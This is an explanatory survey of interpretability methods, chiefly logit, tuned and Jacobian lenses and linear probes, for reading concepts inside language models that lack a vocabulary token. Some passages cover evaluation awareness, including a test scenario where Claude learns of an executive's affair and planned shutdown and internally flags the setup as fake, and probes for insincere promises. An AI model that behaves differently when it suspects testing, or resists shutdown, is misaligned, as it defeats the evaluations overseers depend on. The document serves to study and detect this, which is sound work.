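# Interpreting concepts inside AI models that have no word in the output vocabulary

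## What it means for an internal concept to have no word

Large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in and produce text, but they compute with lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Some correspond to words the model could output, which makes them fairly easy to interpret, but many do not. When a model represents a concept that has no entry in its output vocabulary, researchers have to find the concept, describe it in human terms and show that it affects what the model does. Several of the things people most want to know about a model are of this kind, such as whether it recognises a situation as a test, what it is aiming for and what it plans to do next.

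### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words and word pieces from a fixed list called its vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, and the model can output only tokens on the list. Much of the research below relies on Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Its successor, Llama-3-8b, has 128,000. Developers usually fix the vocabulary before training, with an algorithm that keeps frequent strings whole and splits rare ones, and the splits can be odd. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, point out that Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*. It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

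The model then turns each token into a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-2-7b) and passes it through a stack of layers (32 in that model). In each layer, two components compute something from the list and add the result to it. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward network, or MLP, computes on one position at a time. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. In early layers, the activation holds little beyond the identity of the current token. By the last layer, it holds the information used to predict the next token, and a fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If *h* is the final activation (after a rescaling step) and *u* is the matrix row for a given token, that token's score is the dot product *u · h*. Each token therefore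 has its own direction at the output, and the further the activation extends in that direction, the more likely the model is to predict that token.

Researchers apply the same picture to the middle layers. A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which a model represents a concept more or less strongly. If *v* is a unit vector in that direction, *v · h* measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation *h*, and adding a positive multiple of *v* to *h* strengthens it. This is a working assumption that has been fairly successful.

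A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. Two directions picked at random in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so a fully active concept typically changes the reading of another by less than 2%. With 25 other concepts active at equal strength, these errors partly cancel, and the typical total error is 5 × 0.016, or about 0.08. A model can therefore represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as few are active at once. The superposition hypothesis holds that models actually do this. It does not require the extra directions to correspond to tokens.

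### Five cases

Some internal concepts have a matching token. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered 8. They then applied a lens, a method that turns a mid-layer activation into scores over vocabulary tokens. In the middle layers, *spider* scored near the top, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer became 6.

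Claude's tokenizer also splits ordinary English words such as "blackmail" and "photosynthesis". When the model was representing one of these concepts, the lens of Gurnee and colleagues returned *black* or *phot*, and a human reader had to guess the rest. *Phot* is a fair clue, but a reader who got only *ort* or *he* from Llama-2-7b would have little chance of guessing "northeastern".

Other concepts take a sentence to state, such as "this request is probably a test". Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's internal recognition that it is probably being tested. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. While the model read the emails, the lens returned words including *fake* and *fictional*. These are good hints of evaluation awareness, but they aren't conclusive.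 Gurnee and colleagues note that *fictional* could also appear in a real conversation about works of fiction. A list of single words also doesn't show how the parts of the thought fit together, such as what is fake, who made it up and how sure the model is. It is also unsettled whether a model represents such a thought along one direction or only through several directions together.

A model may also have concepts that people cannot express even in a full sentence. For example, a model trained on many protein sequences might track a regularity in them that no biologist has noticed. This example is hypothetical, and real ones are hard to identify because a concept that nobody can state is hard to tell from noise. The closest thing to evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who found positions where they could make no sense of the top-ranked tokens. They do not know whether the cause is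 noise in the method, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that they failed to recognise.

Grammatical tense is different from all of these, though easy to confuse with them. *Past* is a common token, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a past-tense story in the past tense without trouble, so it must represent the tense somehow. Yet *past* did not appear in the lens readout until the researchers asked the model when the events took place. The representation the model uses to continue the story does not point towards the word.

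From here on, a non-lexical concept is one that the model represents but that no single token in its vocabulary names. Blackmail, the suspicion of a test and the unnoticed protein regularity all qualify. Tense does not, although an investigator who uses only a lens may also find no word for it.

### What "no word" is relative to

"The model has no word for it" can therefore describe the tokenizer, human language, or the model's internal format, and claims in this area often shift between these meanings. A developer can fix the first problem by adding a word such as "blackmail" to the vocabulary. People can fix the second by coining a term, as they did with "evaluation awareness", which doesn't change the model's activations. Neither step helps with tense, which already has a token and a name.

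The slide leads to bad inferences in both directions. When a lens returns fragments, readers may infer an alien concept although the tokenizer has only split a familiar word. They may also conclude that the model lacks a concept because the lens returns nothing relevant, but the tense example shows why that does not follow. Even an intervention can leave the ambiguity unresolved. Gurnee and colleagues tried exchanging token directions inside prompts about countries and about number words. The country exchanges redirected the model's answer in 42 of 48 trials, while the number-word exchanges, at the same strength, did so in none of 48. Number words have tokens, so the tokenizer does not explain the failure. Either the model handles small integers by some route outside the token-linked directions, or its representation of them does not align with those tokens. Gurnee and colleagues leave both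 possibilities open.

### Units larger than a token

The token-erasure study by Feucht and colleagues was early evidence that a model's own units routinely differ from the tokens in its vocabulary. The researchers guessed that the last token of a name might store the others, so that the activation at *Wars* would contain *Star*. To test this, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as input, to predict a nearby token: the current one, the next one, or one of the three before. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each of these positions, in both Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, on about 428,000 tokens of general text. They then ran the probes on sentences about known people, places and works, keeping only sentences that the model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b).

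Instead, the probes' accuracy on both the current and preceding tokens fell sharply within the early layers at the last token of a multi-token name. The drop was milder at the first and middle tokens of names, and tokens outside names showed no such collapse. For single-token names, the probes still recovered the preceding token with nearly 100% accuracy. Multi-token words from Wikipedia showed the same pattern as multi-token names. Feucht and colleagues interpret the erasure as a sign that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens while it forms a representation of the whole. They call the resulting set of representations an implicit vocabulary, and think it includes words, names and set phrases such as "break a leg", whose meaning can't be worked out from the parts.

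They also tried to list that vocabulary. To score a stretch of *n* tokens, they measured how much the probes' probability for the correct token fell between layer 1 and layer 9. They added the drop for the last token to the drops for the tokens one and two places before each position, subtracting a drop instead when the earlier token lay outside the stretch, and divided the total by 1 + 2*n*. Cutting 500 Wikipedia articles into the highest-scoring stretches yielded 1,808 candidate units for Llama-2-7b and 892 for Llama-3-8b. About 45% of the Llama-2-7b candidates were multi-token words or named entities, against 5% for Llama-3-8b. The Llama-3-8b list includes some plausible phrases ("gold medalists") and some incoherent fragments ("game goes in extra time, if the scored"). The method recovered only a small share of the multi-token words and names in the text, under 2% for Llama-2-7b and about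 0.1% for Llama-3-8b.

The evidence for erasure looks solid for English text and two models of one family. The list is not much use as a dictionary, and as the authors say, there is no answer key to check it against. The evidence that a whole has replaced the pieces is also indirect. A failed probe shows only that the pieces have become hard to read off, which is what one would expect if a whole had replaced them.

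Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether a model has an internal unit for a word that its vocabulary splits into several tokens. They took the activation at the word's last token, inserted it into a new prompt as though it were an input token, and asked Llama2-7B to repeat the word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, and it repeated 77.4% of the words from at least one layer. The model may have no unit for the remaining 22.6%, as Kaplan and colleagues suggest, though the prompt could also fail on units that exist. They also tested whether the model merely registers that certain tokens often occur together. A classifier distinguished real words from nonwords made of shuffled tokens with 89% accuracy at the last token, but only 61% at the token before it, where the word was still incomplete.

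In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) give evidence that models use such units. They found some attention heads (the parallel components of an attention layer) that copy whole words from earlier in the text, and others that copy token by token. When they disabled the 32 strongest token-copying heads, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase a sentence it should have repeated, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Disabling the word-copying heads made the models worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but did not impair verbatim copying. Results for the token-copying heads were less clear in one of the four models, Pythia-6.9b.

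Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, then used the weights of the word-copying heads to filter Llama-2-7b's activations. Sums such as Athens − Greece + China, which should give Beijing, were 80% accurate with the filter and 47% without it. Reducing the filter to 256 dimensions did not lower accuracy. A word's meaning therefore seems to be encoded in a fairly small part of the activation, partly separate from its spelling.

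*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how models combine the pieces of a word. They split words that normally have one token, and compared the late-layer activation with the one the intact word produces. In Llama2-7B, *po* + *or* ends up close to "poor", while *err* + *or* stays far from "error". For pairs like this, which share their last piece, transplanting the output of the second layer's attention from the successful case into the failed one closed 53% of the gap between them, now measured by closeness to the successful case's word. For pairs that share their first piece (*fo* + *lder*, *fo* + *od*), transplanting the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and transplanting the MLP's output closed 53%. So attention carries a signal forward from the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last. The same pattern appeared in all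 twelve models they tried. But the method needs an intact single-token version for comparison, so it can't test words that lack one, such as "blackmail".

### The investigator's questions

This evidence from words, names and phrases shows that a model's units need not match its tokens. It doesn't establish whether a suspicion or a plan forms a unit in the same way. Investigators have to check concepts like those case by case, and the questions to ask have a natural order.

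1. Can a lens read the concept as tokens? This is the cheapest thing to try and requires no guess about what is there, but a blank or garbled readout settles little.
2. Can a probe detect it? Now the investigator needs the concept in mind beforehand, and examples with and without it.
3. Can any method describe it, in a phrase or a sentence, when nobody knew to look for it? Such methods cost more, and a fluent description can contain things that the activation does not.
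4. Does the model use it? A probe can pick up information that the model carries along and ignores, so the investigator has to change the activation and watch what happens to the behaviour.

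## Reading activations as vocabulary tokens, and telling when that fails

Reading a middle-layer activation as tokens takes little extra work because the model already contains the unembedding, which it normally applies only to the last layer's activation. A lens applies the unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer. The three lenses in common use differ in what they do to the activation first.

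### Three lenses

The logit lens does nothing first. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the activations of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and decoded every layer as though it were the last:

softmax(W_U norm(*h*))

Here *h* is the activation at some layer and position, norm is the rescaling step before the output, and W_U is the unembedding. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. On GPT-2, the results often made sense. The early layers gave nonsense or crude guesses, and the later layers gave better ones. For example, after the words "GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was *oreceptor* at one layer and the correct *oregressive* at a later one.

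The logit lens relies on intermediate layers using the same coordinates as the final layer, but nothing guarantees that they do. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its activations at every layer and still compute the same outputs, and the lens would return gibberish. Layers tend to keep the same coordinates because each one only adds to the residual stream, but some models keep them much better than others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tried the logit lens on two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of the layers, the top token was often the input token.

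On a third model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, they found that the lens favoured certain tokens regardless of the text. Averaged over many texts, its readouts at most layers differed from the model's real outputs by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of a small Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits from those of one about 75 times larger. A token can therefore rank high in the lens's readouts on almost any text, and someone who looks at a single prompt would not notice.

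Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens to correct for the changing coordinates. It passes the activation through a learned map before decoding it:

softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ *h* + b_ℓ))

Each layer ℓ has its own matrix A_ℓ and constant vector b_ℓ. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction on the same text. These readouts were much less biased than those of the logit lens and predicted the output better at every layer.

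A lens that predicts the output well can hide the steps before it. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a prompt whose answer, "red", requires the model to first work out that the planet is Mars. The tuned lens had learned to infer the likely answer from early signs, so it gave *red* from 38% of the model's depth onwards, and *Mars* appeared only at lower ranks. The logit lens gave *Mars* and then *red* in the upper layers, but below 58% of the depth it returned fragments such as *vah* and *valea*. The researchers also found that in roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant b_ℓ, which is the same for any text.

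Their own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, replaces the learned map with a measured one. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case it records how much each number in the final-layer activation would change if one nudged each number in the middle-layer activation. The J-lens uses the average of many such tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over positions *t*, positions *t′* ≥ *t*, and prompts

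The readout is then softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ *h*)). If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Because *t′* runs over the current and later positions, the J-lens gives high scores to words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point, even if they would make no sense as the next word. On the Mars prompt, it gave *color*, then *Mars*, then *red*.

To compute J_ℓ, one runs the model on each text, backpropagates from each number in the final activation to every earlier layer, and averages the results over positions and then over texts. Averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how that text uses the concept. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

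A small sample seems to be enough to fit the J-lens. It beat the other two lenses with only 10 texts, and more data brought modest gains. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports something similar for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba. The broad difference between early and late layers appeared with a single fitting prompt, and the pattern at 100 prompts closely resembled the one at 1,000.

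### Why a concept would point towards its own name

A lens can work only if the direction for "Mars" inside the model is related to the token *Mars* at the output, and it isn't obvious that it should be. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who reviewed the J-lens paper at Anthropic's request, gives an argument for such a relationship in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026).

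He starts from the fact that models can do several steps of reasoning before they output a single token. To compute (3 + 4) × 2, a model would naturally work out 7 first and then pass it to later layers. The residual stream is the only route from one layer to the next, so the 7 must be there, probably as a direction.

When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves much of its stored information about him at the word "Jordan", before the text shows which fact will be needed. The concept "basketball" may later help it answer a question about his sport or predict the word "stadium". Many parts of the model write this concept and many others read it, so it helps if they all use the same direction for it.

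That doesn't explain which direction they agree on. Nanda argues that one common use of a concept is to output its name. In some contexts, a push along the "basketball" direction makes the model output "basketball", either immediately or after attention has carried the concept to a later position. The average Jacobian captures this effect. He also suggests, more tentatively, that training may align the concept's direction with that of its output token. The components that share a concept could settle on almost any direction, and most influences on that choice vary between prompts and cancel out, but the output token's direction stays the same, so its influence accumulates.

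The same reasoning explains why a Jacobian would outperform a fitted prediction. A regression captures what usually appears at the final layer when the model represents basketball, including everything the later layers compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change to the activation while the model processes an arbitrary text. That change is too small to trigger much further computation, so the readout stays closer to what the activation already contains.

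*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives a different account, in which the average Jacobian approximates the best linear readout of future outputs. The two are equal under idealised conditions, including Gaussian activations, and the paper derives the corrections needed when they differ. These corrections may be large, because real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The practical gap between the J-lens and the tuned lens also suggests large corrections, although some of that gap may arise because the tuned lens is trained to predict only the next token.

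Nanda doesn't expect a one-to-one match between concepts and tokens. Many models split numbers into single digits, but a model that uses twenty-two as an intermediate result probably has a direction for it. A concept that only one component writes and only one other reads doesn't need a shared direction. His argument is therefore strongest for concepts with a common one-token name that the model sometimes outputs. It gives much less reason to expect a clear readout for "this request is probably a test", which a model would express over many tokens and could begin in many ways.

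### A model with four tokens

A model with three dimensions and four tokens can show what the lenses can miss, if we ignore the normalisation step. Let e1, e2 and e3 be orthogonal unit vectors, and let the token directions be e1, e2, −e1 and −e2. The model represents some concept along e3, and the current activation is *h* = (0, 0, 2).

The logit lens takes the dot product of *h* with each of the four token directions. All four products are zero, so each token gets 25% and the readout carries no information. Suppose that the later layers, on average, turn e3 into e1. Then J*h* = (2, 0, 0), and the scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1, 0.14 and 1, so the J-lens gives the first token 7.39/9.52, or about 78%. The J-lens was built for this case, where the concept has a token but is represented in different coordinates.

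If J instead sends e3 to zero, the J-lens also gives 25% to each token. A tuned lens would do no better unless the concept correlated with particular outputs in its training text. A probe that computes e3 · *h* still gets 2 every time, so the concept is fully present even though neither the logit lens nor the J-lens shows it.

A concept can affect the model's output even if its average effect is zero. Suppose that the later layers turn e3 into e1 in half of all texts and into −e1 in the other half. In any single text, the concept strongly favours one token. But the average Jacobian sends e3 to zero, because the two effects cancel.

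Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that this is a general property of the method. For a unit direction *v*, the length of J*v* is a product of three factors:

‖J*v*‖ = a(*v*) × ρ_τ(*v*) × ρ_c(*v*)

The first factor, a(*v*), is the average size of the effect that a push along *v* has on the final layer. The other two lie between 0 and 1. The factor ρ_τ is the share of the effect that remains after averaging over later positions in the text, and ρ_c is the share that remains after averaging over different texts. In the example with cancelling effects, a(*v*) and ρ_τ are both 1 but ρ_c is 0.

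The J-lens therefore favours concepts that have growing effects through the layers, change slowly along the text and work the same way everywhere. A document's topic fits that description well, but a word's grammatical type does not, because it changes from one token to the next. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" would lower ρ_c, since it changes what the model should do with many other concepts. Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on a small transformer they had trained to track hidden variables. When they changed how a variable behaved, the lens's response to it changed as predicted. They also propose variants of the J-lens that pick out faster-changing content, and demonstrate them on the same toy task.

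This matters for the concepts safety researchers care about most, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested. That suspicion may lead to caution in one conversation and a joke in another. The more its effects depend on the context, the less they show up in the average.

### The J-space

Each token's J-lens direction is its row of W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions usually span the whole activation space, and any activation is then some combination of them. To pick out the part that the lens can describe in a few words, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are sparse, non-negative sums of J-lens directions, usually at most 25 of them.

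They measured that number by rebuilding the activation at each position from more and more J-lens directions and noting when the next one helped less than a direction from a random set would. In the first third of the layers, this happened almost immediately. Across the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median was about 25 directions. With that many, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. The rest of the variation lies outside the J-space, as do the large majority of the features that sparse autoencoders find.

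Twenty-five directions may represent fewer than twenty-five separate ideas, because a model may use a cluster of words to represent one idea. For example, after Claude read the single word "shark", its readout included *whale*, *fish*, *swimming* and *ocean*. When Gurnee and colleagues gave it long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the readout at any one time, counting across all the middle layers. At a single layer, the count was one or two.

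Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the average Jacobian selects can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. Variance depends on how much the activations move along a direction, while the Jacobian depends on how that movement affects what happens downstream. The J-space's small share of the variance therefore doesn't show that it is unimportant, or that 90% of what the model represents is both important and beyond the lens.

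A word can rank high in a J-lens readout without being part of the J-space decomposition, because many J-lens directions overlap and the decomposition is a sparse sum that needs only a few of them. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared the two measures for a concept's token and found a rank correlation of only 0.24. The token's coefficient in the sparse sum was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. Readers therefore need to know which of the two a researcher measured.

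### How often the lenses recover a known concept

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts that required the model to work out a known intermediate concept. The sets covered multi-step facts, translation, the order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes, typing errors and word associations. The concept appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The researchers applied each lens at one chosen position per prompt and counted the concept as recovered at *k* if it was among the lens's top *k* tokens at any layer. They then combined the results for different values of *k* into a single score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first.

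The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens scored lowest. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and associations and substantial on the other four sets. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on rhymes and associations. On those two sets, the researchers read the activation at a line break or a full stop, where a good prediction of the next token reveals little about the concept being tested.

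The benchmark is easier than an investigator's real task because a concept counts if it appears at any layer, and the person scoring knows which word to look for. Gurnee and colleagues generally worked with 25 layers, so an investigator reading the top ten tokens at each layer would have up to 250 words to consider for a single position, with no indication of which ones matter.

The more serious limitation is that every concept in the benchmark was a word with its own token. The results show that the J-lens is the best of the three at finding concepts with a name in the vocabulary, but provide no evidence about other concepts. In a separate test, the researchers used 126 prompts where the intermediate concept's name was one to four tokens long. The J-lens did well on one-token names, but its success rate dropped sharply as the names got longer. Some lenses, such as the one in *Verbalizing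 Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), are designed to handle these longer names.

### Replications on GPT-2 and Qwen

Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so outsiders have had to test the J-lens on other models, with mixed results so far.

An independent experimenter fitted the J-lens to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and compared it with the logit lens on 60 new prompts by how highly each ranked the token the model would output next. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers. In the early layers, it typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 43. On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other, with a rank of 221 compared with 220 for the logit lens. It also did worse at predicting the tokens up to five places further on. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of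 30 made no real difference.

The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence against the J-lens than it looks, because the test didn't measure whether the lens recovers intermediate concepts. On Claude, Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token through most of the layers but still the best at recovering intermediate concepts. The logit lens was also invented on GPT-2 and works unusually well on that model. The J-lens's failure on later tokens is harder to discount, because the J-lens averages over future positions, but that test also measures prediction. It is still unknown whether the J-lens recovers intermediate steps in a model as small as GPT-2.

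The attempt did produce two warnings about scoring lenses by rank, the first of which concerns token frequency. Both lenses share a constant term in the final step, and that term had a 0.66 correlation with token frequency. A lens can therefore score well by favouring commas and other common tokens. When the experimenter removed the constant, the logit lens's typical rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The logit lens still did better, but the absolute ranks had depended heavily on a term unrelated to the activation.

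The second warning concerns outlier dimensions, the few coordinates where a model's activations take enormous values. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, the J-lens won at 7 of the 11 layers. But only nine different tokens came top across the 60 prompts, all of them filler, so the apparent improvement came from a lens that returned much the same common tokens whatever the text. The surviving entries traced back to two outlier dimensions that researchers already knew about in GPT-2.

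Nanda's replication used Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger open model from Alibaba. He and two research fellows, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted the J-lens on 25 texts of 128 tokens, leaving out the first four positions of each because the activations there were abnormally large. They found layer bands like those in Claude, though less cleanly separated. The multilingual and typing-error tests replicated. Nanda also counts the association test as a success because related words ranked far above others. Its scores looked poor, but it allowed only one correct answer per prompt.

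The rhyme and arithmetic results did not replicate, perhaps because of experimenter error or because Qwen is the weaker model. The results for multi-step facts were ambiguous. Intervening on the intermediate concept had some effect, but intervening on the answer always had more, so the facts may have been too easy to require a separate step. A model could get from France to Paris by adding a general "capital city" direction, without first identifying the country.

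Nanda considers the core claims replicated. He expects the J-lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses and to produce many false positives. That seems fair. The evidence that the J-lens beats the logit lens across a range of tasks still comes mostly from Anthropic's models.

### Tokens that name a computation

In the Qwen work, the J-lens also often returned 什么意思 ("what does this mean") when the model read an ambiguous line, though nobody had designed the lens to find this. The phrase is a single token in Qwen's vocabulary, which includes many Chinese tokens, some of them whole phrases. It appeared after lines of verse that could have been prose, and on crossword clues, jokes and gibberish, most often at punctuation and line breaks. In the verse examples, words such as *poem* and *song* appeared shortly afterwards. Adding a label such as "A poem:" at the start made the Chinese phrase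 largely disappear.

A token like *Mars* names a value that the model has computed, whereas this phrase seems to name the process of identifying what kind of text the model is reading. When the researchers steered Qwen away from it and three similar phrases, the model missed puns more often. For example, it responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with the health benefits of eggs. The phrase could still be a sign of confusion that accompanies the process without driving it, and steering can also damage a model generally.

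The researchers then found a more mathematical case when they asked Qwen for the least common multiple of two numbers. The token *gcd*, for greatest common divisor, appeared in the middle layers on every question they tried. This suggests that Qwen uses a standard method, multiplying the numbers and dividing by their greatest common divisor. For 27 and 90, that gives 2,430/9 = 270. To check, they located the model's representation of the divisor's value and changed it from 9 to 3. The model then answered 810, which is 2,430/3.

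Changing the direction for the word *gcd* itself did not work this way. The researchers used the token to decide where to look, but to get evidence they had to find the directions for the values separately, by averaging activations over problems with the same divisor.

The researchers found *gcd* through an automated search. They ran the J-lens over ordinary prose in several languages, factual questions, mathematics problems, legal text, dialogue and coding sessions, with 500 to 1,000 samples from each dataset. They recorded every token that reached the top 20 in the middle layers, then used a language model to propose candidates and suggest what computation each might indicate. Filters removed tokens that appeared too rarely or were predictable from the text, and people inspected the rest.

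Besides *gcd*, the search produced 大概率 ("most likely"), which appears before the model hedges between several possible answers. Suppressing it made the model commit to one answer more often. Most other frequent candidates were predictable from the text and, disappointingly, only a handful held up.

The researchers think the vocabulary limits what the search can find. Each J-lens direction corresponds to one token, so the search can only find computations that a single token in Qwen's vocabulary happens to name. "What does this mean" is one token in Chinese but several in English. If the researchers are right, models that work mainly in English have similar representations that the lens cannot show, and the few found in Qwen were found only because its tokenizer happened to have tokens for them.

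The explanation is plausible, but the search doesn't establish it. The filters discarded tokens with an obvious connection to the text, and the name of a computation is often connected to the text. Models may also represent few of their procedures as separate concepts. A lens with a larger vocabulary of phrases could help decide between these explanations, because it should find many more procedures if the researchers are right.

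### What an unreadable result can mean

When a readout is a list of fragments or unrelated words, a missing phrase is only one possible reason. An investigator can rule out some of the others fairly easily.

The first thing to check for is noise. Refitting the lens on different texts should change the tokens that come from averaging errors and leave the others in place. If the same tokens also appear when the lens is run on a few unrelated prompts, they probably reflect token frequency or an outlier dimension, as in the GPT-2 experiment.

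The concept may also be present at a layer where nobody looked. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Before that they are mostly noise, and after it they turn into predictions of the next token. Even within this range, a concept may appear at only some layers. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 ranked first in Claude Opus 4.5's readout at about 71% of the depth. The next intermediate result, 42, followed at about 79%, and the answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. Reading every layer solves this problem where the lens works, but not in the first third, where Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model has no such concepts yet or the lens fails so far from the output.

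If the readout contains pieces of words, like *phot* for "photosynthesis", the concept's name probably takes more than one token. The pieces can also be whole words, which the reader has to recognize as belonging together. For example, Claude's readout for "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, lists *prompt* and *injection* separately. A reader who suspects a particular word can run it through the tokenizer and look for its first piece in the readout.

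A diffuse concept is harder to recognise. If J sends e3 to a direction halfway between e1 and e2 in the four-token model, the J-lens gives 47% to each of the first two tokens. Two tokens are still easy to read, but a real model could spread the same concept over hundreds, and none of them would stand out. This can happen even when the model represents the concept along a single direction. One remedy is to compare readouts on pairs of texts that differ only in the suspected concept and look for many related tokens that all rise a little.

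Finally, the model may have no such concept. A lens readout can't establish this, because it looks the same as when J sends a concept to zero. In both cases, every token in the small model gets 25%. Claude's use of the past tense without *past* in the readout is a real example of a property that the model represents but the lens does not show. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs to check whether the activations differ between texts with and without the concept.

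## Training a probe when the concept can be shown by examples

The most direct way to check whether a model's activations differ between texts with and without a concept is to collect both kinds of text and train a classifier, called a probe, on the activations. This requires labelled examples but no word for the concept, because people only have to sort the texts. For example, few vocabularies will have a token for a promise that the speaker doesn't intend to keep, but a researcher can write fifty such promises and fifty matching sincere ones, then train a probe to distinguish them.

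### From examples to a direction

The researcher first builds pairs of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible, then runs the model on them and records the residual stream at every layer. Researchers often read the last token, since the model has processed the whole text by then. Averaging over several tokens makes the result depend less on any one of them.

The simplest probe is the difference of means. If μ₊ is the average activation over the texts with the concept and μ₋ the average over the others, the concept direction is *v* = μ₊ − μ₋. A new text counts as positive if *v · h* is above the value halfway between the two averages. Logistic regression instead adjusts a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* until the following probability fits the labels as well as possible:

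P(concept | *h*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w · h* + *b*))

A trained probe can give less weight to directions along which activations vary for unrelated reasons, which the difference of means cannot do. It can also more easily fit accidental patterns in the training texts.

Choosing the layer takes care, because a search over dozens of layers can turn up one that does well on a particular test by luck. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained a probe for harmful requests on XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. To avoid picking a layer by luck, Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by type, held out one group at a time for the final test, and chose the layer by cross-validation among the other seven. The chosen layer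 varied a good deal with the group held out, ranging from 12 to 23 for Llama-3.1-8B.

A two-dimensional example shows why the choice of texts matters more than the choice of classifier. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation tracks whether a promise is insincere and the second tracks whether the text is about money. A careless researcher collects insincere promises about money, with activations (3, 4) and (5, 4), and sincere promises about gardening, with activations (0, 0) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 4) and (1, 0), so the difference is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) at unit length. The four training texts score 5.0, 6.2, 0 and 1.2, so with a threshold of 3.1 the probe classifies all of them correctly.

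The probe gives a sincere promise about money at (1, 4) a score of 3.8 and wrongly calls it insincere. An insincere promise about gardening at (4, 0) scores only 2.4, so the probe misses it. Logistic regression with little regularisation relies on topic even more. Its weights on insincerity and topic approach the ratio 1 : 4, because the two groups differ more in topic than in sincerity.

The remedy is to add the missing combinations, which are insincere promises about gardening at (3, 0) and (5, 0) and sincere ones about money at (0, 4) and (2, 4). The averages become (4, 2) for insincere promises and (1, 2) for sincere ones, so their difference is (3, 0). This difference no longer includes the topic, and the probe classifies both new texts correctly.

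### Wording, topic and setting

A probe may also memorise. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that has merely stored the fact that "walk" goes with "verb", and ignores the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They assign each word a random label, keep it the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same type of probe on these labels. The comparison gives a measure called selectivity:

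selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

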